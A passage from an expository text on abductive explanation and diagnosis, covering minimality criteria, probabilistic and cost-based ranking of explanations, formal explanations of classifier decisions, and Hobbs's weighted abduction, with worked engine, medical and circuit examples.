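This deals with much of the qualification problem. The agent need not mention that the lawn was uncovered, because the lawn is normally uncovered when it rains. If somebody questions the explanation, the agent can expand it to "it rained and the lawn was uncovered", which also meets the conditions. However, the ranking must still account for the exceptions.

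Explanations also depend on what the agent considers normal. Suppose that it usually rains and that the lawn is usually covered. Rain then no longer explains wet grass, because the lawn is covered in the most plausible situations where it rains. The explanation is that someone uncovered the lawn, and the rain becomes a background condition, even though water, grass and covers behave as before. Boutilier and Becher consider this a merit, and it matches the way people talk. Few people would explain a fire by the presence of oxygen, although oxygen is as necessary as the spark.

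The account has most of the same problems as entailment. An observation still explains itself. If the sprinkler explains the wet grass and the agent has no information about Fred's office door, then the sprinkler together with the door being open also explains the wet grass. Wet grass can explain rain, just as rain can explain wet grass, because the conditional represents what leads to a belief, not what causes an event.

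Dropping the entailment requirement also lets in some bad explanations. "It rained or the lawn was covered" explains the wet grass, because in the most plausible situations where either is true, it rained and the lawn was uncovered. Requiring entailment would rule this out, because a disjunction would then explain the observation only if each part did so alone. Boutilier and Becher leave such cases to a separate filter based on relevance and informativeness, but do not develop it.

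In a weaker relation, the might explanation, accepting the explanation A need only stop the agent from disbelieving the observation B. Suppose Fred normally shops at the nearest of three supermarkets but today goes to one of the other two. His dislike of the service at the nearest one is a might explanation. It makes his actual choice unsurprising, though it does not predict which of the other two he will choose.

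Consistency-based diagnoses are might explanations. Boutilier and Becher show this by ranking one situation as more plausible than another if its broken components are a proper subset of the other's. Under this ranking, a set of broken components is a might explanation of the observation exactly when it meets Reiter's consistency condition, and the most plausible of these sets are his minimal diagnoses. In the plug-and-bulb circuit with the added fault rule, a broken bulb is a might explanation of darkness, while a broken bulb and plug together are a predictive explanation.

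### Covering some of the observations

An explanation may also entail only some of the observations. Console and Torasso (1991) allow for this in *A spectrum of logical definitions of model-based diagnosis* by combining abductive and consistency-based diagnosis. As Theseider Dupré restates their definition, the user chooses which observations the diagnosis must entail, and the diagnosis need only be consistent with the rest. Choosing all the observations gives abductive diagnosis, and choosing none gives consistency-based diagnosis.

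Applied to the original engine theory and its sixteen candidates, the choice has these effects:

| Symptoms that the candidate must entail | Candidates that pass |
|---|---|
| High fuel consumption and overheating | 3 |
| High fuel consumption only | 4 |
| Overheating only | 10 |
| Neither | 12 |

`{lean}` passes if the chosen subset contains only overheating. The high fuel consumption is still a fact, but nothing explains or contradicts it. If neither symptom is chosen, every set passes, including the empty set, except the four that contain both `rich` and `lean`.

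Console and Torasso use the completeness of the model to decide which observations an explanation need not entail. If the theory includes every possible cause of a symptom, it is reasonable to require that a diagnosis entail the symptom. If some causes are missing, that requirement could rule out the correct diagnosis, so it is safer to require only that the diagnosis be consistent with the symptom. A mechanic who knows all the causes of overheating but few of the causes of high fuel consumption would therefore use the third row. The rule is usable, but it requires people to know where their knowledge is incomplete.

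### Degrees of explanatory power

Probabilities provide a finer scale. Boutilier and Becher mention two probabilistic criteria from the philosophy of science. Hempel required an explanation to make the observation highly probable, while Gärdenfors required only that it make the observation more probable than before. Each gives a yes-or-no answer. Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, proposed a measure that gives a number between −1 and 1. For a hypothesis h and an observation M, it is:

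`power = [P(h | M) − P(h | ¬M)] / [P(h | M) + P(h | ¬M)]`

Here P(h | M) is the probability of the hypothesis given the observation, and P(h | ¬M) is its probability given that the observation is false.

As an illustration, imagine 1,000 cars, of which 100 have low oil. Of the other 900, 90 overheat for some other reason. The power of low oil to explain overheating then depends on how many of the 100 low-oil cars overheat:

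| Low-oil cars that overheat | P(low oil, given overheating) | P(low oil, given no overheating) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100/190 = 0.526 | 0/810 = 0 | 1 |
| 90 | 90/180 = 0.500 | 10/820 = 0.012 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 50/140 = 0.357 | 50/860 = 0.058 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 10/100 = 0.100 | 90/900 = 0.100 | 0 |
| 0 | 0/90 = 0 | 100/910 = 0.110 | −1 |

The top row corresponds to entailment. If low oil always causes overheating, no car has low oil without overheating, so P(h | ¬M) is zero. The numerator and denominator are then equal, and the power is 1. Conversely, the power is 1 only if P(h | ¬M) is zero, which means that any exceptions to the rule have probability zero. Entailment therefore gives the maximum power, and a rule with a few exceptions gives a power close to 1.

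The table also shows that the two older criteria can give different results. When 50 of the low-oil cars overheat, low oil passes Gärdenfors's test, because it raises the probability of overheating from 14 to 50 per cent, but it fails Hempel's. An explanation can also pass Hempel's test and fail Gärdenfors's. Suppose 95 per cent of the cars in a fleet overheat, but only 90 per cent of those with low oil. Low oil then makes overheating highly probable, as Hempel required, but less probable than it was already. Its power is about −0.36, and this negative value seems a better assessment than a pass on Hempel's test.

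If the probability of the observation is fixed, both with and without the hypothesis as a premise, the measure does not depend on how common the hypothesis is. By Bayes' theorem, P(h | M) equals P(h) × P(M | h) / P(M). P(h | ¬M) also contains the factor P(h), so P(h) cancels from the fraction, leaving only terms that depend on P(M | h) and P(M). An exploding milk tanker would almost certainly wet the grass, so it scores at least as well as a sprinkler that sometimes fails, however rarely tankers explode.

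The score also does not penalize irrelevant additions to an explanation. If migraine has no bearing on jaundice, with or without hepatitis, then hepatitis with migraine makes jaundice exactly as probable as hepatitis alone does, so the two explanations receive the same score.

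## Minimal explanations: nothing superfluous, or the fewest assumptions

Rejecting hepatitis and migraine together as an explanation of jaundice requires comparing that explanation with hepatitis alone. The simplest comparisons are based only on which hypotheses each explanation contains.

### Preference orders

A preference order is a relation ⪯ between sets of hypotheses, where S ⪯ S′ means that S is at least as good as S′. S is strictly better if S ⪯ S′ holds and S′ ⪯ S does not. An explanation is acceptable under such an order if no other explanation is strictly better. Liberatore and Schaerf, in *Compilability of Abduction*, read ⪯ as "at least as likely as". They assume that the order does not depend on the observations. They also assume that any non-empty collection of explanations has a best member, so a problem that has explanations always has an acceptable one.

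Two orders are basic:

- Subset order: S ⪯ S′ if S′ contains every hypothesis in S. The best explanations are the subset-minimal ones, which have no proper subset that is also an explanation.
- Size order: S ⪯ S′ if S has no more hypotheses than S′. The best explanations are those of minimum size.

The engine with both symptoms has the explanations `{rich, low_oil}`, `{rich, low_water}` and `{rich, low_oil, low_water}`. The third is not minimal in either order, because it contains the other two and has more hypotheses than they do. The two remaining sets are incomparable in the subset order, since neither contains the other, and they tie in the size order, so neither order helps the mechanic choose between low oil and low water.

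Liberatore and Schaerf give a similar example, in which a document in the typesetting language TeX fails to compile. Any one of four possible causes is enough to produce the error, and two of the causes exclude each other, so there are eleven explanations, counting combinations. Liberatore and Schaerf call one that combines three separate mistakes "overly pessimistic". Both orders leave only the four single causes.

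### Where the two criteria differ

Separating the criteria takes a theory in which one cause does alone what two others do only together:

- `a → m`
- `b ∧ c → m`

Here `a` might be a failed water pump, `b` a half-blocked radiator, `c` a very hot day and `m` an overheating engine. If all three causes are on the list, `m` has five explanations: the four sets that contain `a`, and `{b, c}`. Both `{a}` and `{b, c}` are subset-minimal, since neither `b` nor `c` is enough alone, but only `{a}` has minimum size.

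Every explanation of minimum size is also subset-minimal, although the converse does not hold. If a proper subset of a minimum-size explanation S were also an explanation, it would have fewer hypotheses than S, so S would not have minimum size. Minimum size is therefore the stricter criterion.

### Removing one hypothesis at a time

An explanation is subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets is also an explanation. Checking this directly for an explanation with twenty hypotheses means testing 1,048,575 subsets. Eiter and Gottlob's Proposition 2.1 reduces this to twenty tests, because an explanation is subset-minimal exactly when removing any one of its hypotheses leaves a set that is not an explanation.

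One direction is immediate, because S without one hypothesis is a proper subset of S. For the other direction, suppose that S is an explanation but not subset-minimal, so some proper subset S′ of S is also an explanation. Choose a hypothesis h that is in S but not in S′, and let R be S without h. R lies between S′ and S, so it is also an explanation, as the section on consistency showed. R has the required entailment by monotonicity, because S′ does, and it is consistent with the theory because S is. Removing h alone therefore leaves an explanation.

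When entailment is monotonic, an explanation S with a superfluous part of any size also has at least one member that is superfluous on its own. We can therefore test S by removing one member at a time and checking only entailment, since removing a member cannot make S inconsistent. Reasoning from repairs of inconsistent data is not monotonic, so this test could fail there.

The proposition also yields a procedure for finding a subset-minimal explanation. The procedure starts from any explanation, goes through its hypotheses in some order, and drops each one if the entailment still holds without it. One pass is enough, because a hypothesis that is indispensable in a larger set remains so after others are dropped. The order affects the result, though. From `{a, b, c}`, trying `a` first removes it and leaves `{b, c}`, whereas trying `b` first removes `b` and then `c`, leaving `{a}`.

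No such local test exists for minimum size. Take the theory that contains only `b ∧ c → m`, where `{b, c}` is the smallest explanation, and then add the rule `a → m`. The new rule changes nothing about `{b, c}` or its subsets: the full set still entails `m`, and `{b}`, `{c}` and the empty set still do not. Yet `{b, c}` no longer has minimum size. A test that examines only the set and its parts would give the same answer before and after, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. One has to establish that no smaller explanation exists anywhere, including among sets that share no member with the one in hand. (A later section covers what this costs.)

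### Occam's razor

Writers usually defend both criteria by Occam's razor. Poole quotes William of Ockham: "What can be done with fewer [assumptions] is done in vain with more." But "fewer" can mean only some of the same assumptions, or a smaller number of different ones. The argument is much stronger for subset-minimality than for preferring the explanation with the fewest assumptions.

Suppose S is a subset of S′. Whenever all the hypotheses in S′ are true, so are all those in S, which means S′ can never be more probable than S. This holds however common each fault is, however the faults depend on one another, and whether or not the symptoms have been observed. The extra hypotheses in S′ add a risk of error and nothing to the entailment, since S already entails everything observed. The argument needs entailment as well as probability, because on probability alone the best choice would be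 to assume nothing, as the empty set cannot be wrong.

Liberatore and Schaerf describe both orders as assuming that all hypotheses are equally likely, but the subset order does not require an assumption that strong.

Counting does need something of the kind. If the hypotheses are independent and each has probability p, then k of them are all true with probability pᵏ, which shrinks as k grows. Without equal probabilities, the smaller set can be the less likely one. Poole's objection is that one should not always prefer one rare disease to two common ones. To put numbers on it, a disease that affects one person in 100,000 is forty times less probable than two independent diseases that each affect one person in fifty. (The next section takes up unequal probabilities.)

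When faults are dependent, the explanation with the fewest faults can also be less probable than a larger one, even if every fault is equally common. Suppose each fault occurs in one car in 100. Two unrelated faults then occur together in one car in 10,000. Three faults that usually share a cause, such as a flood, may occur together in nearly one car in 100, making the set of three far more probable than the set of two.

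Poole also complains that slight changes in how one represents a domain change the count. If we use the naming device from an earlier section to name "`b` and `c`" `bc`, and add `bc` to the list of hypotheses, `{bc}` ties with `{a}`, although nothing about engines has changed. Subset-minimality is less sensitive to such changes. A new name can add a subset-minimal explanation, but it cannot remove one made of the old hypotheses, because that explanation still has the same subsets.

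For these reasons Poole does not compare explanations by counting their assumptions. He could not think of a case in which anyone would want the superfluous assumptions that set inclusion rules out.

### Several causes at once

Doctors have a standard answer to Occam's razor, Hickam's dictum: "a patient can have as many diseases as he damn well pleases". The case report *Not Everything Has a Single Diagnosis* describes a patient who was vomiting blood and had chest pain and trouble breathing. Together, these symptoms looked like Boerhaave syndrome, a rupture of the gullet. Further tests instead showed three separate conditions, which were a collapsed lung, acute pancreatitis and bleeding in the upper digestive tract.

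A program that minimises the number of diagnoses would have returned only Boerhaave syndrome, which was wrong. Subset-minimality does better. Suppose the theory includes rules that a collapsed lung causes chest pain and trouble breathing, and that the bleeding causes the vomiting of blood. Then `{collapsed_lung, bleeding}` is also subset-minimal and remains a candidate alongside Boerhaave syndrome. Subset-minimality still excludes the pancreatitis, because the three symptoms can be derived without it.

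The reply to the objection is that leaving out a hypothesis does not deny it. As Poole points out, a program that does not assume a disease has not thereby assumed its absence. `{collapsed_lung, bleeding}` was true of this patient, though incomplete. Poole also proves that if some explanation is true, then some subset-minimal explanation is true, because one can discard the superfluous hypotheses from the true explanation, and any part of a true set is true. Keeping only the explanations with the fewest hypotheses, however, can exclude every true one. If the real causes of the overheating are `b` and `c` while `a` is false, the only minimum-size explanation is still `{a}`.

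The reply works only if people read an explanation as "at least these faults". If they read it as "these faults and no others", a minimal explanation can easily be false, and the probability argument fails too. Suppose that 100 cars have low oil and 80 of them are also low on water. "Low oil and nothing else" is then true of at most 20 cars, while "low oil and low water" is true of 80. A mechanic who sees only overheating and gets the answer `{low_oil}` has learned that low oil would be enough to cause it, but should still check the water.

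How much this matters in medicine depends on how often patients have several unrelated diseases at once. Aberegg, Poole and Locke (2024) studied this in *Hickam's Dictum*. (This is Brian Poole, not the author of Theorist.) According to MDedge's *As Populations Age, Occam's Razor Loses Its Diagnostic Edge*, they examined 220 published case records and clinical problem-solving reports, and the final diagnosis was unifying in every one. Journals tend to publish puzzles with satisfying solutions, so this count probably overstates the support for Occam's razor. A unifying diagnosis can also include more than one disease, if one leads to another. A separate review in the same work covered articles about Hickam's dictum and found that 40 per cent of the multiple diagnoses were causally linked. According to Newswise's summary, independent diseases, each with its own symptoms, were a rare minority.

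Causal links of this kind violate the independence that counting assumes. There is also some evidence that stopping at one diagnosis does harm. MDedge reports that older patients with a known chronic illness were 30 to 60 per cent less likely to be treated for an unrelated condition than similar patients without that illness.

### Explaining a classifier's decision

Machine learning researchers apply the same criteria to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes. An abductive explanation of a classifier's decision is a subset-minimal set of the input's features that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that some authors call these "prime implicant explanations" or "sufficient reasons".

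Suppose a bank's program approves a loan if the applicant owns a home, or has both a job and savings. An applicant with all three gets the loan. To explain the decision, hold some of the applicant's values fixed and let the others vary:

| Values held fixed | Possible applicants who share them | How many the program approves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 |
| Job | 4 | 3 |
| Savings | 4 | 3 |
| Job and savings | 2 | 2 |
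| Home | 4 | 4 |

Owning a home guarantees approval, and so does having both a job and savings. `{home}` and `{job, savings}` are both abductive explanations, but only `{home}` has minimum size. The program has the same structure as the rules `a → m` and `b ∧ c → m`. *ExplAIner* (2026) gives an example with four features, all equal to 1, where one abductive explanation consists of the first and second features and the other consists of the first, third and fourth.

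Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, showed how to state the task of explaining a classifier's output as an abductive problem in Eiter and Gottlob's sense. The theory describes the classifier, the hypotheses are the input's actual feature values, and the observation is the output. The theory must not include the input, because it would then entail the output without any hypotheses.

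The hypotheses here are known facts, such as whether the applicant owns a home. They are automatically consistent, since the real input makes every feature value true at once. The remaining question is which of these facts are enough to guarantee the result.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* cites Occam's razor for requiring subset-minimality, but the argument from probability does not apply when every feature value is certain. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) points out that without minimality, one could return the whole input as the explanation, since it always guarantees the output. Short explanations are also easier to read and more general. In the loan example, `{home}` covers four possible applicants, while `{job, savings}` covers two.

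### How large the explanations are

The usual method is the single pass described above, which starts with the whole input and drops each feature that is not needed for the guarantee. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) uses it to explain decisions about individuals, and notes that the result depends on the order of removal and need not be the smallest. Ignatiev and colleagues found that order also mattered for images of handwritten digits. When they removed pixels from the top left to the bottom right, the explanation consisted mostly of the bottom of the picture. It was logically correct, but gave readers little idea of why the image was classified as a 1 or a 3. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre gave a different explanation of the same decision.

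In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues found that minimum-size explanations were slightly smaller than subset-minimal ones but took much longer to find. They trained small neural networks on twelve datasets with 9 to 32 features. On the nine datasets where both searches finished within half an hour, subset-minimal explanations used about 58 per cent of the features on average, and minimum-size ones about 53 per cent. On the other three, only the subset-minimal search finished in that time. For images of digits, which have 784 pixels, finding a subset-minimal explanation took about 53 seconds on average, and the search for a minimum-size one never finished within an hour.

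For simpler models, the smallest explanation can be the faster one to find. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, study linear classifiers, which add up weighted features to get a score. The classifier outputs yes if the score is above an upper threshold, no if it is below a lower one, and no decision otherwise.

Explaining a yes starts from the worst case, where every feature takes the value that lowers the score most. Fixing a feature at its actual value raises this worst-case score by a known amount that does not depend on the other features. One can therefore fix the features with the largest gains first and stop when the worst-case score reaches the upper threshold. No other set of the same size raises the score more, so no smaller set would reach the threshold. If the classifier gave no decision, the explanation must keep the score between the two thresholds.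 Fixing a feature may help greatly with one threshold but little with the other, so no single ranking works, and Fernandes and Rocha use an integer programming solver instead.

They compared their method with an earlier one that guarantees only subset-minimality. These are three of their average results:

| Inputs | Features | Minimum-size method | Subset-minimal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar readings, no decision | 60 | 39.3 features, 0.005 seconds | 48.8 features, 4.6 seconds |
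| Emails, no decision | 57 | 44.0 features, 0.006 seconds | 48.9 features, 3.8 seconds |
| Images of a 3 or an 8, decided | 784 | 253.2 features, 0.02 seconds | 361.3 features, 67.6 seconds |

The earlier method is slow because it solves a separate optimisation problem for every feature. One reported average looks wrong. For undecided heart patients, the minimum-size explanations average more features than the subset-minimal ones (6.84 against 6.61), which is impossible if both methods solved the same problem for the same patients.

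Even the smallest of these explanations are long, because the guarantee covers every possible value of the remaining features. Fernandes and Rocha also tried Anchors, a popular method that samples inputs and accepts a rule that is right at least 95 per cent of the time. For emails that the classifier did decide, Anchors' explanations used 1.2 features on average, while explanations with a full guarantee used 28.2.

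One could keep a precise definition but ask only that the output stay the same with some minimum probability. The one-at-a-time test then fails. Suppose an input consists of two dials, each set at random to 0, 1 or 2, and the classifier says yes if both dials are at 0 or neither is. The input to explain has both at 0, and the output must stay yes with a probability of at least one half:

- With both dials fixed, the output is certain to be yes.
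- With only one fixed at 0, it is yes only if the other is also at 0, which has probability 1/3.
- With neither fixed, it is yes for five of the nine settings, which has probability 5/9.

The full set is an explanation, and removing either dial leaves a set that is not, but removing both leaves one that is. Fixing another feature can lower the probability, so the monotonicity that Eiter and Gottlob's proof relied on no longer holds.

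Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) proved in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that monotonicity returns if one averages over all inputs instead of explaining a single decision. For each input, one fixes the chosen features at that input's values and finds the probability that the output stays the same, then averages these probabilities. Fixing another feature never lowers this average. For the dials, it is about 0.51 with neither fixed, 0.56 with one and 1 with both. Removing features one at a time therefore gives a subset-minimal set again. Bassan and colleagues showed that this takes polynomial time for any classifier that is itself fast to run, provided that one computes the probabilities from a fixed dataset. For a single decision by a neural network, no polynomial-time method exists under the same conditions unless P equals NP. The averaged version identifies the features that largely determine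 the bank's decisions in general, so an applicant who wants to know why the bank approved one loan still needs the explanation of that decision.

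## Priorities, penalties and probabilities

Subset-minimality and minimum size both leave the mechanic with `{rich, low_oil}` and `{rich, low_water}`, and neither criterion helps choose between them. A mechanic usually has a reason to prefer one, since some faults are more common or cheaper to repair than others. To use this knowledge, we must add to the problem either an order among the hypotheses or a number for each.

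### Levels of hypotheses

Eiter and Gottlob's method of prioritization divides the hypotheses into levels, with those that the user is least willing to assume on level 1. It compares two explanations S and S′ one level at a time:

1. Take the level-1 hypotheses in each. If those in S are a proper subset of those in S′, then S is better and the comparison ends.
2. If S and S′ contain the same level-1 hypotheses, compare their level-2 hypotheses in the same way, and continue down the levels until they differ.
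3. If neither set contains the other at the level where they first differ, neither explanation is better.

In Eiter and Gottlob's version of the engine problem, `rich` and `low_oil` form level 1, which leaves `lean` and `low_water` for level 2:

| Explanation | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `{rich, low_oil}` | `rich`, `low_oil` | none |
| `{rich, low_water}` | `rich` | `low_water` |
| `{rich, low_oil, low_water}` | `rich`, `low_oil` | `low_water` |

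On level 1, the explanation with low water contains only `rich`, a proper subset of what the other two contain. It is therefore preferred, regardless of its level-2 hypothesis.

An explanation that wins in this way is always subset-minimal, because dropping an unnecessary hypothesis improves the explanation on that hypothesis's level and changes nothing on the levels above. But it does not always have the fewest hypotheses. In the earlier theory, `a` alone causes `m`, and `b` and `c` cause it together. If `a` is on level 1 and the others are on level 2, `{b, c}` beats `{a}`. An explanation with fifty level-2 hypotheses would also beat `{a}`, so levels cannot express the view that one serious fault is about as hard to believe as three ordinary ones.

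Molick and Belle also rank without numbers, but they order the states that an agent considers possible by plausibility and use that order to select explanations.

### Penalties from probabilities

A penalty is a non-negative number attached to a hypothesis. An explanation's total is the sum of its hypotheses' penalties, and the explanation with the lowest total is preferred. If every penalty is 1, the total is the number of hypotheses. Penalties can also represent the levels above. If `rich` and `low_oil` have a penalty of 3 each and `lean` and `low_water` have a penalty of 1 each, a level-1 fault adds more to the total than both level-2 faults together. The three explanations then have totals of 6, 4 and 7, so the low-water explanation is again preferred.

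Probabilities provide a less arbitrary way to set the numbers. If the hypotheses h₁, …, hₙ in an explanation S are independent, the probability that all of them are true is the product of their probabilities. Logarithms turn products into sums, so let the penalty of h be log(1/P(h)):

`log(1/P(h₁)) + … + log(1/P(hₙ)) = log(1/P(S))`

The right-hand side falls as P(S) rises, so the explanation with the lowest total has the highest joint probability. The base of the logarithm does not affect the ranking. In base 2, each extra point on the total halves the probability.

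P(S) is the probability of the explanation before anyone has seen the symptoms. By Bayes' theorem, its probability afterwards is P(S) × P(M | S) / P(M). P(M | S) is 1 because the theory and S together entail M, and P(M) is the same for every explanation, so the ranking stays the same once the symptoms are known. If the theory and S did not entail M, one would have to add log(1/P(M | S)) to the total.

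Suppose that 5 per cent of cars have a rich mixture, 10 per cent have low oil and 2 per cent have low water. The penalties in base 2 are about 4.32, 3.32 and 5.64:

| Explanation | Joint probability | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| `{rich, low_oil}` | 0.005 | 7.64 |
| `{rich, low_water}` | 0.001 | 9.97 |
| `{rich, low_oil, low_water}` | 0.0001 | 13.29 |

Low oil is now the preferred explanation, with five times the probability of low water, whereas the levels favoured low water. The results differ because putting low oil on level 1 and low water on level 2 treats low oil as much less plausible than low water. That could be right for a car whose oil somebody topped up yesterday, but not for one drawn at random from the population above. Neither calculation can show which setting suits the car in the garage.

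Penalties, unlike a count of hypotheses, can rank two common causes above one rare one. Suppose `a` has probability 0.001, while `b` and `c` are independent and have probability 0.1 each. Then `{a}` has a penalty of 9.97 and `{b, c}` has a total penalty of 6.64. The joint probability of `b` and `c` is 0.01, ten times the probability of `a`.

### Absent faults and dependent faults

The total covers only the hypotheses in the explanation. The 0.005 for `{rich, low_oil}` includes cars that are also low on water. To get the probability of these faults and no others, one must also multiply by the probability that the water is full, which gives 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.0049. For a rich mixture and low water with enough oil, the figure is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.0009. (The rich mixture already rules out a lean one.)

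When faults are rare, these extra factors are close to 1 and seldom change the ranking, but with common hypotheses they can reverse it. Suppose `a` has probability 0.3, and `b` and `c` have 0.5 each. `{a}` has a joint probability of 0.3 and `{b, c}` has 0.25, so `{a}` has the lower total penalty. But "`a` and neither of the others" has probability 0.075, while "`b` and `c` without `a`" has 0.175. The best explanation therefore depends on whether people read an explanation as "at least these hypotheses" or "exactly these hypotheses".

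Dependence between faults can cause larger errors. Suppose half the cars with low water also have a rich mixture, because their owners neglect both. The two faults then occur together in one car in 100, twice as often as a rich mixture with low oil. Adding their separate penalties would still give the pair a total of 9.97 and pick low oil.

Sentences in the theory can also create dependence. *Probabilistic Horn abduction and Bayesian networks* (Poole, 1993) considers a theory that forbids `a` and `b` together. Assuming `a` then means also assuming that `b` is false, and the probability of the explanation should reflect both assumptions. If the theory also forbids `a` with the only alternative to `b`, then `a` is impossible, whatever probability the user gave it.

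### Penalties as costs

A garage could also use penalties to represent repair costs. If correcting the mixture costs £80, topping up the oil £15 and topping up the water nothing, the low-oil explanation costs £95 and the low-water one £80. The car's owner would prefer the low-water explanation because it is cheaper to fix, but that is no reason to believe it.

When deciding what to test, it is useful to consider the money or time each test takes as well as the probabilities, but adding amounts of money to logarithms of probabilities would be meaningless. Suppose the mixture is rich and exactly one of the two fluids is low. The figures above give a probability of 84 per cent that it is the oil and 16 per cent that it is the water. Checking the oil takes ten minutes, checking the water takes one, and the mechanic stops on finding the fault. Starting with the oil takes 10 + 0.16 × 1, or about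 10.2 minutes on average, while starting with the water takes 1 + 0.84 × 10, or about 9.4, so the mechanic should check the water first even though the oil is more likely to be low.

Poole thinks that finding the real diagnosis is usually not worth the cost of the tests, and that explanations are useful mainly for calculating probabilities to base decisions on.

### The cheapest reading of a sentence

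Understanding a sentence can also be a search for the explanation with the lowest penalty. Hobbs's *Abduction in Natural Language Understanding* treats interpretation as proving the content of a sentence from what the speaker and hearer both know, and assuming whatever the hearer cannot prove. These assumptions are the new information. If both know that there is an office in Boston and that John works for it, a hearer of "The Boston office called" has to assume only that a call took place. The proof also settles that the office is in Boston, rather than related to it in some other way, and that a person who works there made the call.

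Most sentences have several such proofs. Mark Stickel's method for ranking them, weighted abduction, gives each statement in the sentence a cost for assuming it outright. If there is a rule `P → Q`, the hearer can assume P instead of Q, at the cost of Q multiplied by a weight on P. The weight is usually greater than 1, which favours short proofs. But if a rule has two conditions and the hearer already knows one, assuming the other can have a lower cost than assuming Q. One assumption can also prove several statements, and its cost counts only once. *A Prolog-Like Inference System For Computing Minimum-Cost Abductive Explanations In Natural-Language Interpretation* describes a program that avoids repeating the same instance of an assumption, so that its cost isn't counted twice.

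Hobbs uses the example "The plane taxied to the terminal". A plane may be an aeroplane or a tool for smoothing wood. Taxiing may be an aeroplane's movement on the ground or a person's ride in a cab, and the terminal may belong to an airport or a computer. Hobbs gives no costs, so suppose that it costs 10 to assume each of the plane, the terminal and the taxiing outright. The condition in a one-condition rule has a weight of 1.2, and each condition in a two-condition rule has a weight of 0.6.

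The woodworking reading costs 12 for the tool, 12 for the computer terminal, and 6 each for the person and the cab ride, or 36 in all. The airport reading goes as follows:

1. An aeroplane would account for the plane, at a cost of 12.
2. An aeroplane (6) moving on the ground (6) would account for the taxiing. Both uses of "aeroplane" can refer to the same one, so the hearer merges them and keeps the lower cost, 6.
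3. Airports have aeroplanes, so the hearer can assume an airport instead, for 6 × 1.2 = 7.2.
4. An airport terminal (12) would account for the terminal, and an airport (14.4) would account for the airport terminal. The hearer has already assumed an airport for 7.2, so this adds nothing.
5. The total is 7.2 for the airport and 6 for the movement on the ground, or 13.2.

Assuming all three statements without explanation would carry a penalty of 30. The airport reading has the lowest penalty because a single airport accounts for so much of the sentence. Without merging, its penalty would be 42, higher than that of either alternative.

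The lowest-cost interpretation can still be wrong if the hearer tries to explain too little. For example, a friend remarks to a parent that little Johnny is acting up, and the parent replies, "Boys will be boys." Taken literally, this is a tautology, so the hearer can prove it without any assumptions. Hobbs argues that the hearer must also explain why the parent said it. The literal reading does not explain this, but "boys misbehave, so Johnny's behaviour is not my fault" does. The remedy is therefore to add to M rather than change the costs. *Weighted Abduction For Plan Ascription* (Appelt and Pollack, 1992) applies the method to behaviour more generally, using weights to compare explanations of what someone is trying to do.

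### Are the weights probabilities?

The weights in the airport example are not logarithms of probabilities. The cost of assuming the airport is 7.2 by one line of reasoning and 14.4 by another, but the airport's probability is the same in both cases. A probabilistic reading requires a fixed cost for each assumption and a separate cost for each uncertain rule.

Charniak and Shimony (1990) gave such a reading in *Probabilistic Semantics for Cost Based Abduction*. They define the cost of a proof as the sum of the costs of its assumptions and rules, and they proved that finding the lowest-cost proof is equivalent to finding the most probable assignment of values in a Bayesian network, given the observations. A Bayesian network is a directed graph of variables, without cycles, that specifies how probable each value of a variable is given the values of the variables that directly influence it.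 *Cost-based abduction and MAP explanation*, a later version of the work, adds a simple best-first search for the lowest-cost proof.

Hobbs attaches the penalty for using a rule to an extra assumption, the `etc` atom from an earlier section. "Birds fly" becomes "a bird flies if certain unstated conditions hold", and the hearer can assume those conditions but never prove them. The atom still has no content, but its penalty is lower for more reliable rules. With logarithmic penalties in base 2, a rule that holds nine times in ten would have a penalty of 0.15, and one that holds half the time would have a penalty of 1.

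Hobbs credits Charniak and Shimony with considerable progress towards a mathematical foundation for the weights, but admits that there was still little practical experience with the method. Testing it properly would require a large knowledge base and many texts.

### Adding up the explanations

Poole's probabilistic Horn abduction uses all the explanations, not just the best one. A theory consists of if-then rules and lists of alternatives with probabilities. Exactly one alternative in each list is true, and choices from different lists are independent. For the engine, one list might give the mixture as rich (0.05), lean (0.05) or normal (0.90), so it is never both rich and lean.

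Poole illustrates the method with three inverters in a row. A working inverter turns "on" into "off" and "off" into "on". Each inverter works with probability 0.95, is shorted and passes its input through unchanged with probability 0.03, or is blown and always outputs "off" with probability 0.02. The input to the first is equally likely to be on or off. A technician finds that both this input and the final output are off, although three working inverters would have turned the output on. There are eight minimal explanations. Multiplying the probabilities in each, including 0.5 for the input, gives:

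| Fault | Inverters assumed to work | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First shorted | second and third | 0.0135 |
| Second shorted | first and third | 0.0135 |
| Third shorted | first and second | 0.0135 |
| Third blown | none | 0.0100 |
| First blown | second and third | 0.0090 |
| Three explanations with several faults | none | 0.0003 in total |

The probabilities add up to 0.060, the probability of what the technician saw. The probability that a particular inverter works is the sum of the probabilities of the cases in which it does, divided by this total. Poole gives 0.76 for the second inverter. The same calculation gives about 0.61 for the first and 0.60 for the third, so the second is the least suspect. Looking only for the most probable explanation would not show this, because the three explanations with a single short all tie for first place. Each has a probability of only 23 per cent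 given the observation, so a technician who picked one would probably be wrong.

The sum is correct only if no two explanations can both be true. In the engine example, `{rich, low_oil}` and `{rich, low_water}` both include the cars with all three faults, so adding 0.005 and 0.001 counts those cars twice. To prevent this, Poole orders the rules for each symptom and adds to each rule a condition that the earlier ones do not apply. Low water then causes overheating only "if the oil is full". The two explanations now have probabilities of 0.005 and 0.0009, which add up to 0.0059. The probability of low oil is therefore 0.005/0.0059, or about 85 per cent.

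The rules must also include every cause. If they do not, Poole adds a hypothesis that the symptom occurred "for some other reason", with its own probability. This hypothesis allows for unlisted causes, such as a stuck thermostat, and so lowers the probability of the listed faults.

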